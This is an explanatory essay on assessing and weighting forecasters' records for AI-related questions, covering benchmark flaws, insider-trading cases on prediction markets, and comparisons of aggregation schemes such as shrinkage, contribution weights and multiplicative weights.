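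The survey's figure for RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering, is incomplete. The 1.13 came from running Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested. If 1.13 is a simple average of the five tasks, the score on all seven would be (5.65 + 2m) / 7, where m is the average on the two missing tasks. A forecast of 1.3 would be closer to 1.13 than a forecast of 0.9, but 0.9 would be closer to the seven-task score if m were below about 1.03.

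Sometimes a whole benchmark stops being a good measure. In February 2026 OpenAI said this had happened to SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix software bugs. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first flaw makes scores too high and the second makes them too low.

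Flaws in the benchmark could have affected the AI Digest survey, where the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88% and the outcome was 80.9%. Epoch AI thought that 5% to 10% of the problems were probably faulty. If the best model failed all of those, it solved between 85% and 90% of the sound ones, and the median forecast was about right. But if the training data included some of the answers, the model's real ability was lower than its score, and the median forecast was even further off. The score alone doesn't show which correction to make. The analyst should use the published figure, because that is what the survey asked about, and note that small differences between forecasters on this question mean little.

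Companies can influence public leaderboards too. Polymarket has run markets on which company has the best AI model, and settles them using the LMArena leaderboard, which ranks models by having people vote between the answers of two unnamed models. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation, while the version it released ranked much lower. Forecasting that ranking correctly would have required knowing which version Meta had entered. Companies also test unreleased models on the leaderboard under code names, so their staff can learn how a model is doing before traders do.

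### Judges and unclear wording

In late 2025, traders bet over $59 million on whether Polymarket's own US platform would open by the end of December. Polymarket opened the platform to a small group of testers in November, and traders disagreed about whether that made it "live". Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reports that the dispute went to a blockchain vote. A rule excluding closed betas, like the one in the Gemini contract, would have answered the question.

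Unclear wording also distorts honest forecasts. Suppose someone thinks a model has an 80% chance of reaching 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapted setup and a 20% chance with the standard one. If they think the judge is equally likely to accept or reject adapted setups, their honest forecast is 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the judge decides. With a clear question they would have forecast 80% or 20%, and would have scored 0.04 if the outcome they thought more likely had happened. Their worse score would partly reflect doubt about the judge. Organizers who notice an ambiguity can fix this by clarifying the rules before the question closes and inviting everyone to update.

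Forecasters can fairly be tested on a judge's rules if those rules are public. Mayland's low forecast for the 2027 Millennium question relied on the Clay Mathematics Institute's published waiting period, which any panelist could have looked up. Mayland deserves credit for taking the rule into account, but that doesn't show that Mayland predicted the mathematics better than the other panelists.

### The Google search case

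On May 27, 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They allege that he used confidential data to bet on Google's "Year in Search", an annual list of top trending searches. Polymarket's contracts included one on the most-searched person of 2025, according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026).

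The charging documents describe the following sequence, as Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* and Sidley Austin's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) summarize them:

1. Around October 15, 2025, Spagnuolo looked up the data in an internal tool and began betting the next day. The account, "AlphaRaccoon", backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person.
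2. On November 27 he checked again and learned that the singer d4vd had overtaken Lamar. About three hours later the account bet on d4vd, whose odds were close to zero.
3. On December 4 Google published the list. Across at least 23 contracts, the account's bets were almost all correct.

*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Spagnuolo risked $2,754,092 and made a profit of about $1.2 million. His lawyers have told the judge about several defenses they are considering, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*. Sidley Austin considers it an open question whether US commodities law covers bets on search rankings.

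If the allegations are true, the switch from Lamar to d4vd shows how little judgment the bets required. In October the account backed Lamar, who was then leading, and that bet turned out to be wrong. The account won because its owner could look at the data again and switch.

The record would still look impressive in a test of skill. If all 23 bets had been right and an analyst randomly reversed each one independently, as in the Polymarket tests described earlier, only one random version in 8.4 million would match the real record. But all 23 bets depended on one list, so the analyst should reverse either all of them or none, and then half the versions would match.

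Grouping bets into episodes would not catch an insider who repeatedly bets on confidential information. An employee who correctly bets on eight separate product launches has eight independent successes, which at even odds would happen by chance once in 256 tries. The record would also hold up in later data, because the employee would still have access to that information. Tests of significance and persistence can show that someone has an advantage, but not whether it comes from judgment or from confidential information.

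A company can have many possible insiders. Google said the engineer had used "a tool available to all employees", according to Insurance Journal's *Google Engineer Charged With Insider Trading on Polymarket* (2026). Before the charges, Gizmodo reported that the same account had also won more than $150,000 by picking the launch day of Gemini 3.0. That bet is the closest to an AI forecast, but the prosecutors' announcement does not mention it.

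### Bets on AI companies

OpenAI has fired an unnamed employee who allegedly used confidential information to bet on prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which cites Wired.

Other suspicions of insider trading rest only on timing. In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*. In *Prediction markets*, the newsletter The Deep View doubted that anything improper had happened, since few people would risk a job at OpenAI for a few thousand dollars.

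People do take that risk. A video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast traded only about $4,000 on contracts about MrBeast's videos, with "near-perfect" success, and lost the job over it, according to Fortune (2026). So the small sums in the OpenAI case don't rule out insider trading. But four winning accounts don't prove much either, because many people bet on release dates and those who lost attracted no attention.

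### What the platforms do

Kalshi, the US exchange, fined the video editor $20,000 and suspended them for two years. It opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). Its staff search social media and employment records for links between a bettor and an event. Kalshi also bars salaried campaign staff from trading on elections and checks traders' names against campaign finance records.

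In June 2026 Sidley Austin reported that a leading platform would require some users to verify their employer before trading in markets at higher risk of insider trading or manipulation. These checks would be useful on AI contracts because staff at a few companies hold most of the inside information, but they would not catch an employee who passes a tip to a friend. Tournament organizers can similarly ask entrants where they work and exclude questions about their employer from their scores.

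### Whether insiders make prices better

Gizmodo reports that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted people with inside information, on the grounds that their bets provide a signal. According to The Deep View, some supporters of prediction markets consider insider trading a benefit because it moves prices towards the truth.

Insider trading can make a market's forecasts more accurate. Suppose an insider's purchases push a price from 2% to 40%. If the event happens, the price's Brier score improves from 0.96 to 0.36, and everyone who relies on the market has a better forecast. An official who only wants to know when a model will launch may not care why the price became more accurate.

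Letting insiders trade creates two problems. First, traders who expect to lose to insiders have a reason to stay away, which may make the market worse on questions that no insider can answer. Second, some insiders control the event they bet on. In July 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, settled charges against a former congressman over a contract on an event he controlled. He had to pay $35,000, about half of it profit from the trades, and accept a three-year trading ban, according to Foley & Lardner (2026). A lab executive who bet on a launch date could set the date to win the bet. The price would then be accurate only because the bet had changed the event.

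Making prices more accurate doesn't make an insider a better forecaster. Seward & Kissel's *When Content Becomes Confidential* (2026) lists three ways to profit on a prediction market: judging public information better than others, clairvoyance, and controlling the outcome. Only the first helps in forecasting other subjects. If the allegations are true, the Google engineer needed only early knowledge of the outcome, which would not help anyone forecast chip supply or a rival's benchmark scores.

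Suppose a lab employee answers 30 questions, ten of them about their employer. Their average Brier score is 0.02 on those ten and 0.24 on the other 20, while the crowd averages 0.20 on both. Over all 30 questions the employee averages 0.17 and seems better than the crowd, but they do worse on the 20 questions that require judgment. Their forecasts deserve extra weight only on their employer's plans, and only while they work there and can lawfully share what they know.

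Insiders also make other people's records harder to interpret. An outsider who gave d4vd a 5% chance scored 0.90, even though the forecast was reasonable. Someone who noticed the price jump after the insider's bet and copied it scored better without knowing anything more about the outcome. The fairest comparison uses forecasts made before anyone could have known the answer, or at least before the price moved.

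### Rescoring the record

The analyst can deal with all these problems in the same way:

1. Tag each question, before looking at scores, with anyone who could have changed the answer or known it early.
2. List every plausible resolution of the tagged questions, including leaving the question out.
3. Score all the forecasters under each resolution.
4. Report each forecaster's record with and without the tagged questions.

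In this invented example, forecasters A and B answered 20 questions, four of which have tags. A positive lead means A had the better total Brier score.

| Questions | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 questions without tags | | | +0.60 |
| A model scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 | 80% | 30% | +0.45 if the adapted run counts, −0.55 if not |
| OpenAI's persuasion risk level rises to high | 60% | 20% | 0 if left out, −0.32 if resolved as no |
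| OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Astra by the end of October | 85% | 60% | −0.36 |
| B's employer launches a model on time, and does | 30% | 95% | −0.49 |
| All 20 questions | | | between +0.20 and −1.12 |

A total is the sum of the results for each question, so the analyst can find its range by adding up the best results and, separately, the worst results, without trying every combination. The exception is when one ruling applies to several questions. For example, if adapted setups count for one ARC-AGI-3 question, they should count for all of them.

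A is ahead on the 16 questions without tags, but B is ahead overall unless both disputes go A's way. Without the question about B's employer, A's lead ranges from +0.69 to −0.63, so who is ahead depends on how the judges rule. Someone who wants forecasts of technical progress should rely mostly on the 16 untagged questions, which favor A, although they are too few to show that A is the better forecaster. Someone who wants forecasts of release dates has a reason to look at B's other forecasts about launches.

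Dropping every tagged question is rarely practical. In the AI Digest survey, only the question about public concern was beyond the companies' direct control, and Epoch AI notes that even its outcome varied slightly with the period used to average the polls. The analyst should therefore rescore tagged questions, and drop one only when its plausible outcomes are too far apart to compare forecasters.

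The date of a forecast also affects how much a tag matters. When the AI Digest survey closed, nobody at the labs could have known their end-of-2025 revenue. But OpenAI's staff could have known o3's FrontierMath score before the company announced it partway through the survey. The analyst can use each entrant's employer and answer date to tag individual forecasts that may have drawn on inside knowledge.

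Organizers can avoid much of this work when they write new questions. For a benchmark question, they can name the version, the setup and the evaluator, and state what happens if the benchmark changes or nobody runs the test. For a launch question, they can state whether a closed beta counts. They can also stop accepting forecasts well before insiders are likely to know the answer.

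## Turning scores into weights

After grouping a record into episodes and checking it for windfalls, gaming and inside knowledge, an analyst still has to turn the scores into weights. A weighting scheme assigns each forecaster a share of the total weight, and the aggregate is the average of their forecasts weighted by those shares. Schemes range from ignoring the record to using every score in it. A scheme that uses more of the record can gain more from real differences in skill, but it can also lose more when the scores reflect luck.

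The three forecasters from the 20-question example show how much the choice matters. The bold one lost slightly to the crowd on 19 questions and beat it by 0.72 on a shock, the steady one beat it slightly on every question, and the copier matched it. Suppose the next question looks like the shock, and the copier forecasts 10%, the steady forecaster 15% and the bold one 70%.

### The equal-weighted mean and the median

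The equal-weighted mean and the median don't need a track record. The mean gives each of N forecasters a weight of 1/N, which produces 32% here, and the median takes the middle forecast, 15%.

The mean works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the mean's error has variance

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With ρ = 0.6, averaging five forecasters reduces the variance to 0.68σ² and averaging 300 reduces it to 0.60σ², so most of the benefit comes from the first few. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, gives an example from Jack Soll, who asks students how many dollars' worth of nickels fit in a water bottle. A single guess is off by $45 on average, the mean of two guesses by $35 and the mean of three by $30.

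A few extreme forecasts, including those from fake accounts, barely move the median, but the same is true of forecasts from an informed minority. If the bold forecaster went from 70% to 99%, the median would stay at 15%.

Copiers distort both. With 100 copiers instead of one, the mean would fall from 32% to 11%. The analyst should therefore count the crowd's forecast once, however many people submit it.

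### Averaging the top few

Soll, Rick Larrick and Albert Mannes proposed a compromise called a select crowd. The analyst ranks the forecasters by past accuracy, gives each of the top k a weight of 1/k, and gives everyone else zero. The analyst therefore needs the track record only to identify which forecasters belong near the top.

By the formula for the mean's error, with ρ = 0.6, five forecasters beat a crowd of 300 if their individual error variance is about 12% lower than the crowd's. Soll and colleagues tested small groups on a long-running survey of professional economists. When they ranked the economists on the previous five quarters, the average of the top ten was more accurate than the average of the whole panel, and adding more people made it worse. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri could also pick out in advance a small group of fantasy soccer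 players that did better than the larger crowd.

Economists answer the same questions every quarter, and fantasy soccer players make new choices every week, so both have long records. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) points out that finding elite forecasters in geopolitics took thousands of people answering hundreds of questions over several years.

When there are few forecasters, a single event can change the method's result a lot. The two best of the three forecasters are the bold one and the steady one, so the combined forecast is 43%. Without the shock, the two best would be the steady one and the copier, and the combined forecast would be 13%.

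### Contribution weights

A forecaster with an average score can still be useful if they are right when everyone else is wrong. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, measure this directly. A forecaster's contribution is the improvement in the crowd's score from including them:

contribution = average of (crowd's Brier score without them − crowd's Brier score with them)

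Forecasters with a negative contribution get no weight, and the others get weights proportional to their contributions. Someone who submits exactly the average of the others' forecasts contributes zero.

Budescu and Chen tested the method on a public website where 1,233 volunteers had forecast 104 current events. To limit the effect of chance, they used only the 420 people who had answered at least ten, and they predicted each event with weights calculated from the rest. Converted to Brier scores, the results were:

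| Scheme | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Contribution weights, 220 positive contributors | 0.117 |
| Equal weights for those 220 people | 0.135 |
| Equal weights for all 420 | 0.163 |
| Weights from past scores, about 220 best | 0.199 |
| Weights from past scores, all 420 | 0.227 |

Contribution weights improved on the equal-weighted mean by 28%, and about 60% of that gain came from choosing whom to include. Weights based on raw past scores did worse than equal weights. The volunteers chose their own questions, so their raw scores partly reflected how easy those questions were. The result is therefore evidence against weighting by raw scores, but not against weighting by scores relative to the crowd.

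A second test on 90 later events is more convincing because the weights were calculated only from events that had already resolved. Contribution weights beat the mean on 71 of them. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) also applied the method to a multiyear geopolitical tournament, and Chen says it works best when the crowd has some expertise, from training or teamwork.

Budescu and Chen chose not to rely on the best performers because a few extreme predictions can skew their scores, but contributions can be skewed in the same way. Suppose that on the 19 ordinary questions the crowd said 20% and nothing happened. To match the scores in the example, the steady forecaster must have said about 17% and the bold one 22%. On the shock, the three forecasts average 32%, or 40% without the steady forecaster. The steady forecaster beat the crowd on the shock, but their contribution of −0.11 cancels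 their positive contributions on the other 19 questions. The bold forecaster is the only positive contributor and gets all the weight.

Contribution scores also reward exaggeration. Adding a forecast f to a crowd moves its mean by d = (f − m)/n, where m is the mean of the others and n is the size of the crowd including the newcomer. If the outcome is o, the contribution is

2d(o − m) − d²

A forecaster who believes the event has probability p maximizes their expected contribution by reporting m + n(p − m), where n is the size of the crowd and m is the average forecast of its other members. In a crowd of 20 whose other members average 10%, a forecaster who believes 12% does best by reporting 50%. The method is therefore vulnerable to people who know the formula and want a high weight, although Chen lists dishonest forecasters among the things it can withstand. Contributions are safest to use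 on forecasts that people made for some other purpose.

### Cooke's classical model

The methods so far need a crowd with a shared history. Roger Cooke's "classical model" needs only a short test, which makes it popular for problems such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear safety. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) explain that it treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and asks how well the data support it. The usual procedure is:

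1. Ask each expert about ten "seed" questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5% value, a median and a 95% value.
2. Calculate a calibration score, the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit the true answers at least as badly.
3. Calculate an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. Multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, and give zero to anyone whose calibration score is below a cutoff.

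A few misses can change the calibration score a lot. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges miss two of ten true values, one on each side, and another's miss four, two on each side. If the remaining values split evenly above and below each expert's medians, the calibration scores are about 0.83 and 0.10. If the two experts' ranges are equally narrow, the second expert gets about an eighth of the first's weight.

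According to Budescu and Chen, earlier comparisons generally found that Cooke's weights beat equal weights and the best single expert. They also relay a warning that such weights tend to concentrate on a few people, which hurts performance when the seed questions differ from the questions of interest. Cooke and Colson (2015), in *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, report many comparisons on the seed questions themselves, a test that favors weights fitted to those questions.

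A survey such as AI Digest's, where people gave ranges for seven quantities, could supply seed questions for AI. But the calibration test assumes the answers are independent. If a single model release made an expert miss three benchmark scores, the test would count one mistake three times, and the expert would look badly calibrated. The method also doesn't fit the three forecasters in the example, who gave probabilities for yes/no questions.

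### Skill estimates with shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls each forecaster's average score towards the group's:

estimated skill = g + B × (x − g), where B = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here x is the forecaster's average lead over the crowd, g is the group's average, s is the standard error of x, and τ is the standard deviation of true skill across forecasters. A longer record has a smaller s and a B closer to 1, so the estimate is near g for a short record and near x for a long one.

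The correlation between two halves of a record estimates B for a record of half the length. In the Good Judgment Project it was 0.74, so about a quarter of a forecaster's apparent lead on 21 questions should disappear. Among the Hybrid Forecasting Competition's volunteers it was 0.36, so almost two-thirds of the apparent lead should disappear.

The ranking of the three forecasters depends on s. Here g is 0 and τ is 0.01. The bold forecaster's average lead is 0.0265 and the steady one's is 0.0139.

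| | Bold | Steady |
|---|---|---|
| Average lead over the crowd | 0.0265 | 0.0139 |
| Estimated skill, one common variance (B = 0.18 for both) | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Standard error from own scores | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| Estimated skill, own variance (B = 0.07 and 0.87) | 0.002 | 0.012 |

With a common variance, everyone's lead shrinks by the same proportion, so the bold forecaster stays first. With separate variances, the steady forecaster moves well ahead. The bold forecaster's scores are 19 small losses and one huge gain, and the average lead is smaller than its standard error. The steady forecaster's scores barely vary, so the method treats that lead as almost certainly real.

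This protects against a windfall, but it can also give too little weight to real foresight. The scores of someone who foresees shocks vary widely, because shocks are rare and calling one correctly improves a score a lot. Suppose the bold forecaster really could foresee shocks and got the same result on every further 20 questions. Their estimated skill would overtake the steady forecaster's only after about 280 questions and 14 shocks. Meanwhile, weights proportional to the estimates would put the aggregate at 22% on the next question. If the event happened, the aggregate's Brier score would be 0.60, compared with 0.47 for an equal-weighted mean.

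An estimate from a forecaster's own scores can also be overconfident. The earlier forecaster who says 5% where the crowd says 1% loses by the same small amount each time until one of the events happens, so their estimated standard error is zero and the method treats them as certainly worse than the crowd. It's better to calculate the variance from the forecasts. If a forecaster says a, the crowd says b and the event has probability p, the variance of the difference between their Brier scores is 4(a − b)²p(1 − p). The analyst has to assume a value for p, such as the midpoint between the forecasts.

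Researchers tested such weights on new questions in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. They ranked the volunteers by estimated skill and used the ranks as weights on the last 64 questions of the first season. Every weighted forecast beat the unweighted one, but by only 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations. Skill estimates that allowed for each question's difficulty and timing added at most 0.07 standard deviations over simpler ones. In the second season, the schemes that used past accuracy did not differ significantly from one another. Most of the benefit came from having some valid measure of skill.

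Written explanations can give forecasters with no record a better starting point than the group's average. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had language models score 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project for 60 reasoning patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. A combined score correlated at 0.51 with forecasters' accuracy in the same season, and at 0.46 in a separate study. The previous year's accuracy was still a better guide to skill. The explanations were more useful for identifying weak forecasters than the best ones, which suits a scheme that begins by excluding people.

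### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights update after every question. Each forecaster starts with the same weight, and the analyst multiplies it by a factor that falls as the forecaster's loss rises:

new weight = old weight × e^(−η × loss)

The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The rate η controls how fast the weights change. Using each forecaster's lead over the crowd instead of their loss gives the same weights, because the crowd's loss is the same for everyone.

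With Brier scores and a rate of 2, the 19 ordinary questions multiply the bold forecaster's weight by 0.68, and the shock multiplies it by 4.2. After rescaling, the bold forecaster has 0.51 of the total weight, the steady one 0.31 and the copier 0.18. Without the shock, the bold forecaster would have 0.22. At a rate of 0.5, the bold forecaster would have 0.38 with the shock and 0.30 without it, so a lower rate limits how much a forecaster gains from one shock.

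With log scores and a rate of 1, the method is the same as Bayes' rule for someone who thinks exactly one forecaster states the true probabilities. The shock would then raise the bold forecaster's weight sevenfold relative to the copier's, because the bold forecaster gave the outcome a 70% chance and the copier gave it 10%.

At a rate of 0.5, these weights guarantee that the aggregate's total Brier score won't exceed the best forecaster's by more than 2 ln N, where N is the number of forecasters, no matter how outcomes arise. For 300 forecasters the limit is 11.4. That is negligible over 10,000 questions, but over 64 it is 0.18 per question, which is almost no protection. The proof does not cover a plain weighted average at a rate of 2. Matching the best forecaster is also a modest goal, since a simple average often does better.

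Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, run a version called Hedge separately for each combination of forecasts, so that it learns what to do when, for example, one expert forecasts 30% and another 70%. This extracts more information but splits the track record among all the combinations.

Multiplicative weights can shrink so much that someone who forecasts badly for years and then improves may need years of good scores to regain influence. A variant called fixed share prevents this by collecting a small fraction α of all the weight after each question and dividing it equally among the N forecasters, so that nobody's weight falls below α/N.

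Fixed share makes recent results count for more. With a learning rate of 2 and α = 5%, the bold forecaster ends with a weight of 0.56 if the shock comes last. If the shock comes first, small losses on the next 19 questions reduce that weight to 0.36, level with the steady forecaster's. Ordinary multiplicative weights give the bold forecaster 0.51 in either order. Fixed share therefore suits forecasters who change, such as a bot whose developer keeps updating it, but it exaggerates a windfall from the latest episode.

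### The schemes compared

The last column gives the aggregate on the new question, where the bold forecaster says 70%, the steady one 15% and the copier 10%.

| Scheme | Bold | Steady | Copier | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | | | | 15% |
| Shrinkage, own variance | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0 | 22% |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 32% |
| Multiplicative weights, rate 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 42% |
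| Top two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 43% |
| Shrinkage, common variance | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0 | 51% |
| Contribution weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 70% |

The same 20 questions support anything from 15% to 70%, depending on how each scheme treats the shock.

### Capping the influence of one episode

The analyst can cap how much a single episode changes the weights. With multiplicative weights at a rate of 2, a cap of 1.5 on the factor by which any episode can change a forecaster's weight, relative to the crowd's, lowers the bold forecaster's share from 0.51 to 0.27. The steady one then leads with 0.46.

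Caps matter even more when an episode decides several questions. In an earlier example, one model release settled eight questions on which forecaster A said 70% and forecaster B said 30%. A's total lead was 3.2, which at a rate of 2 would give A about 600 times B's weight. Using A's average lead in the episode, 0.4, reduces that to 2.2 times.

The cap should apply to the weights and not to the scores that decide prizes or rankings. Suppose an organizer caps each gain or loss against the crowd at 0.1, and the crowd says 10%. A forecaster who says 16% gains the full 0.1 if the event happens and loses about 0.015 if it doesn't. Saying 70% gains the same 0.1 but risks losing 0.1. Anyone who knows about the cap should say 16%, however sure they are that the event will happen.

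Like separate variances, a cap gives too little weight to a bold forecaster who really did have better foresight. But the weight can still grow with each new success, so three correct calls on separate shocks count about three times as much as one on the logarithmic scale that multiplicative weights use. A cap of 1.5 is a judgment about how much anyone can learn from one event, and the analyst should set it before seeing the scores.

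### Weights by subject and the fading of old results

Skill in one area may not carry over to another. Budescu and Chen applied their method to professional forecasts of European inflation and economic growth from 1999 to 2011. Of the forecasters, 27% made a positive contribution on both, 32% made a negative one on both, and 41% helped on one but not the other. Contribution weights improved inflation forecasts by 7%. On growth, neither the weighted nor the unweighted average beat a forecast that spread probability evenly over the possible ranges, so there was little skill for the weights to pick out.

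Dividing a record by subject also makes each part shorter. In the test on 90 later events, contribution weights within a subject improved on the mean by 54% for military questions and 53% for politics. For the 16 economic questions, they were 10% worse than the mean.

Shrinkage is a compromise between one overall weight and a separate weight for each subject. The analyst estimates a forecaster's overall skill, then shrinks their score in each subject towards it instead of towards the group's average. Someone who has answered three questions on chip supply gets almost their overall weight on that subject, while someone who has answered 100 gets a weight that mostly reflects those answers. Reasonable subjects for AI are technical progress, company decisions, and regulation or public opinion, since forecasters who do well on one often have no special knowledge of the others.

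Old results can fade in a similar way. The analyst multiplies each score by λ, a number slightly below 1, once for every question that has resolved since. This loses some of the evidence, because a long record with λ = 0.9 carries only as much information as (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) = 19 equally weighted questions. The averages also depend on when the shock occurred. With the same λ, the bold forecaster's average lead is 0.073 if the shock came last and 0.001 if it came first, while the steady forecaster's is 0.019 if it came last and 0.011 if it came first.

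There is some evidence that forecasters' skill changes over time. Among 76 inflation forecasters with at least ten predictions, Budescu and Chen found 15 who scored poorly overall but contributed positively in most periods. Some started badly and improved, and others did the reverse. A bot's skill can change more abruptly than an economist's, because its developer can replace the underlying model. When that happens, the analyst should treat the new version as a new forecaster and shrink its skill estimate towards its predecessor's.

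### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists have found since the 1960s that simple averages of forecasts often beat combinations with carefully estimated weights. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. In *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, Lin and Chen (2023) review two common explanations, that past events may differ from future ones and that there may be too little data. Several well-known studies had between 24 and 100 observations.

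Some algebra shows how few questions are too few. Suppose an analyst combines two forecasters by giving the first a weight w, and the best possible weight is w*. Using w instead of w* raises the expected Brier score by

(w − w*)² × V

where V is the average squared gap between the two forecasts. Equal weights therefore cost (½ − w*)² × V. If the analyst estimates the weight from n independent questions, the error in the estimate costs about R/n on average, where R is the Brier score of the best combination. Estimation pays off only when n is above R / ((½ − w*)² × V). With R = 0.15:

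| Typical gap between forecasts | Best weight on the better forecaster | Cost of equal weights | Questions needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 1,500 |
| 10 points | 0.7 | 0.0004 | 375 |
| 20 points | 0.7 | 0.0016 | 94 |
| 20 points | 0.9 | 0.0064 | 23 |

Estimating weights helps soonest when the forecasters disagree a lot and one is much better. When two good forecasters usually agree, equal weights lose almost no accuracy. Estimating weights for N forecasters from n independent questions adds about (N − 1)R/n to the error per question, so freely estimating ten weights from 64 questions would add about 0.021. That is nearly as large as the superforecasters' lead over the public in the original ForecastBench study.

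Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, accept targeted weights when judges have established records and stable accuracy. *A hypothesis test algorithm for determining when weighting individual judgments reliably improves* (2024), the published version of their work, points out that any weighting scheme is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. It proposes a statistical test for whether weighting is likely to improve accuracy or just add noise.

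Even the best weighted average of forecasts may be less accurate than another way of combining them. Suppose an event has a 10% chance before anyone looks at the evidence, and two experts each say 30%. Any weighted average of their forecasts is 30%, which is right if they read the same article. But if they found separate pieces of evidence that are independent given the outcome, the right answer is 62%, because each piece multiplies the odds by about 3.9. To combine the forecasts correctly, the analyst has to know how the experts' information overlaps.

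Guo and colleagues give an example in which track records don't help. One expert gives a one-third chance of rain for the first two-thirds of a period and a two-thirds chance after that. The other gives a two-thirds chance for the first third and a one-third chance after that. Both are calibrated and have the same average Brier score, 0.22, so any scheme based on their scores weights them equally, and the combined forecast scores 0.20. But both can be calibrated only if it never rains in the middle third, when both give a one-third chance. Someone who works this out can improve the score to 0.15.

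Lin and Chen prove that learning such patterns from data can take an enormous record. In their model, each of n experts sees one of m possible signals and reports the probability it implies. The analyst sees past reports and outcomes and wants a rule whose expected squared distance from the best possible forecast is at most ε. If the experts' signals can be related in any way, the number of past questions needed is at least on the order of

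mⁿ⁻² / ε

The number of questions needed grows exponentially with the number of experts, because the analyst has to learn how often each combination of signals occurs and each added expert multiplies the number of combinations. With ten experts, five signals and ε = 0.01, the analyst needs about 39 million questions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

If the experts' signals are independent given the outcome, about 1/ε² questions are enough for any number of experts (10,000 for ε = 0.01). The best rule then multiplies the odds as in the 62% example, and the only unknown is how common the event is. Forecasters of AI who follow the same announcements are far from independent in this sense.

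The theorem is about finding the best of all possible rules, but choosing a few weights is much easier, as the R/n formula shows. The theorem also assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as past ones. Lin and Chen note that the general problem is very hard even under this favorable assumption, so it's reasonable to expect less from elaborate rules on AI questions, where the assumption is doubtful.

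### Combining language models

Forecasting bots have long records on the same questions, so learned weights should help bots more than people. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* with 70 language-model forecasters on ForecastBench. They sorted the forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 shared yes/no questions. They learned weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. In each group, they tested whether two weaker models together could match the strongest one.

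| Result on the test questions | Learned weights | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in which at least one weaker pair matched or beat the best model | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Share of all 1,121 pairs that did so | 28% | 6% |
| Share of pairs that did at least as well as both members | 96% | 66% |

The figures for groups are hard to interpret because Peng and colleagues used the test scores to pick the strongest model and the best pairs, and luck inflates the top scores. The figures for all pairs are better evidence that learned weights help. But the random split makes the learned weights look better than they are, as it did with the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, because both halves cover the same events.

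The learned weights also did not have to add up to 1, so they could lower every forecast if a pair's probabilities were generally too high. Peng and colleagues say that correcting individual models this way can't generally explain the results. Still, an analyst could get the benefit of recalibration without judging which forecaster is better.

Adding more models helped little. Pairs produced a successful combination in 11 groups, sets of three in 12, and sets of four and five in 11. Peng and colleagues describe other 2026 studies that suggest why. Aitchison and colleagues found that frontier models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so a weaker model with different errors may add more than another strong one. Jeddi and colleagues found that the more accurate a language model is, the more its forecasts resemble the human crowd's. Douven compared methods of combining 15 models and found that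 learned methods beat both the individual models and classical averages, partly by using the amount of disagreement between models.

An analyst choosing bots should therefore look at their scores and at how correlated their errors are. Three bots built on the same language model may together deserve little more weight than one of them alone.

### Choosing a scheme

The right weighting scheme depends mainly on the record's effective sample size, which correlated questions reduce. The AI Digest survey, with ten resolved questions, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 38 on several subjects, both fall in the first row of the table below. Metaculus's 64 yes/no questions on AI probably belong there too once the analyst allows for correlation.

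The limits suit a panel of reasonably good forecasters. Weighting helps earlier in an open crowd with many very poor ones, as it did for Budescu and Chen, whose volunteers had forecast only 23 events each on average. An analyst with such a crowd can move one row down.

| Effective sample size | Scheme | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | Median or equal-weighted mean, counting copiers once | Ignores real differences in skill |
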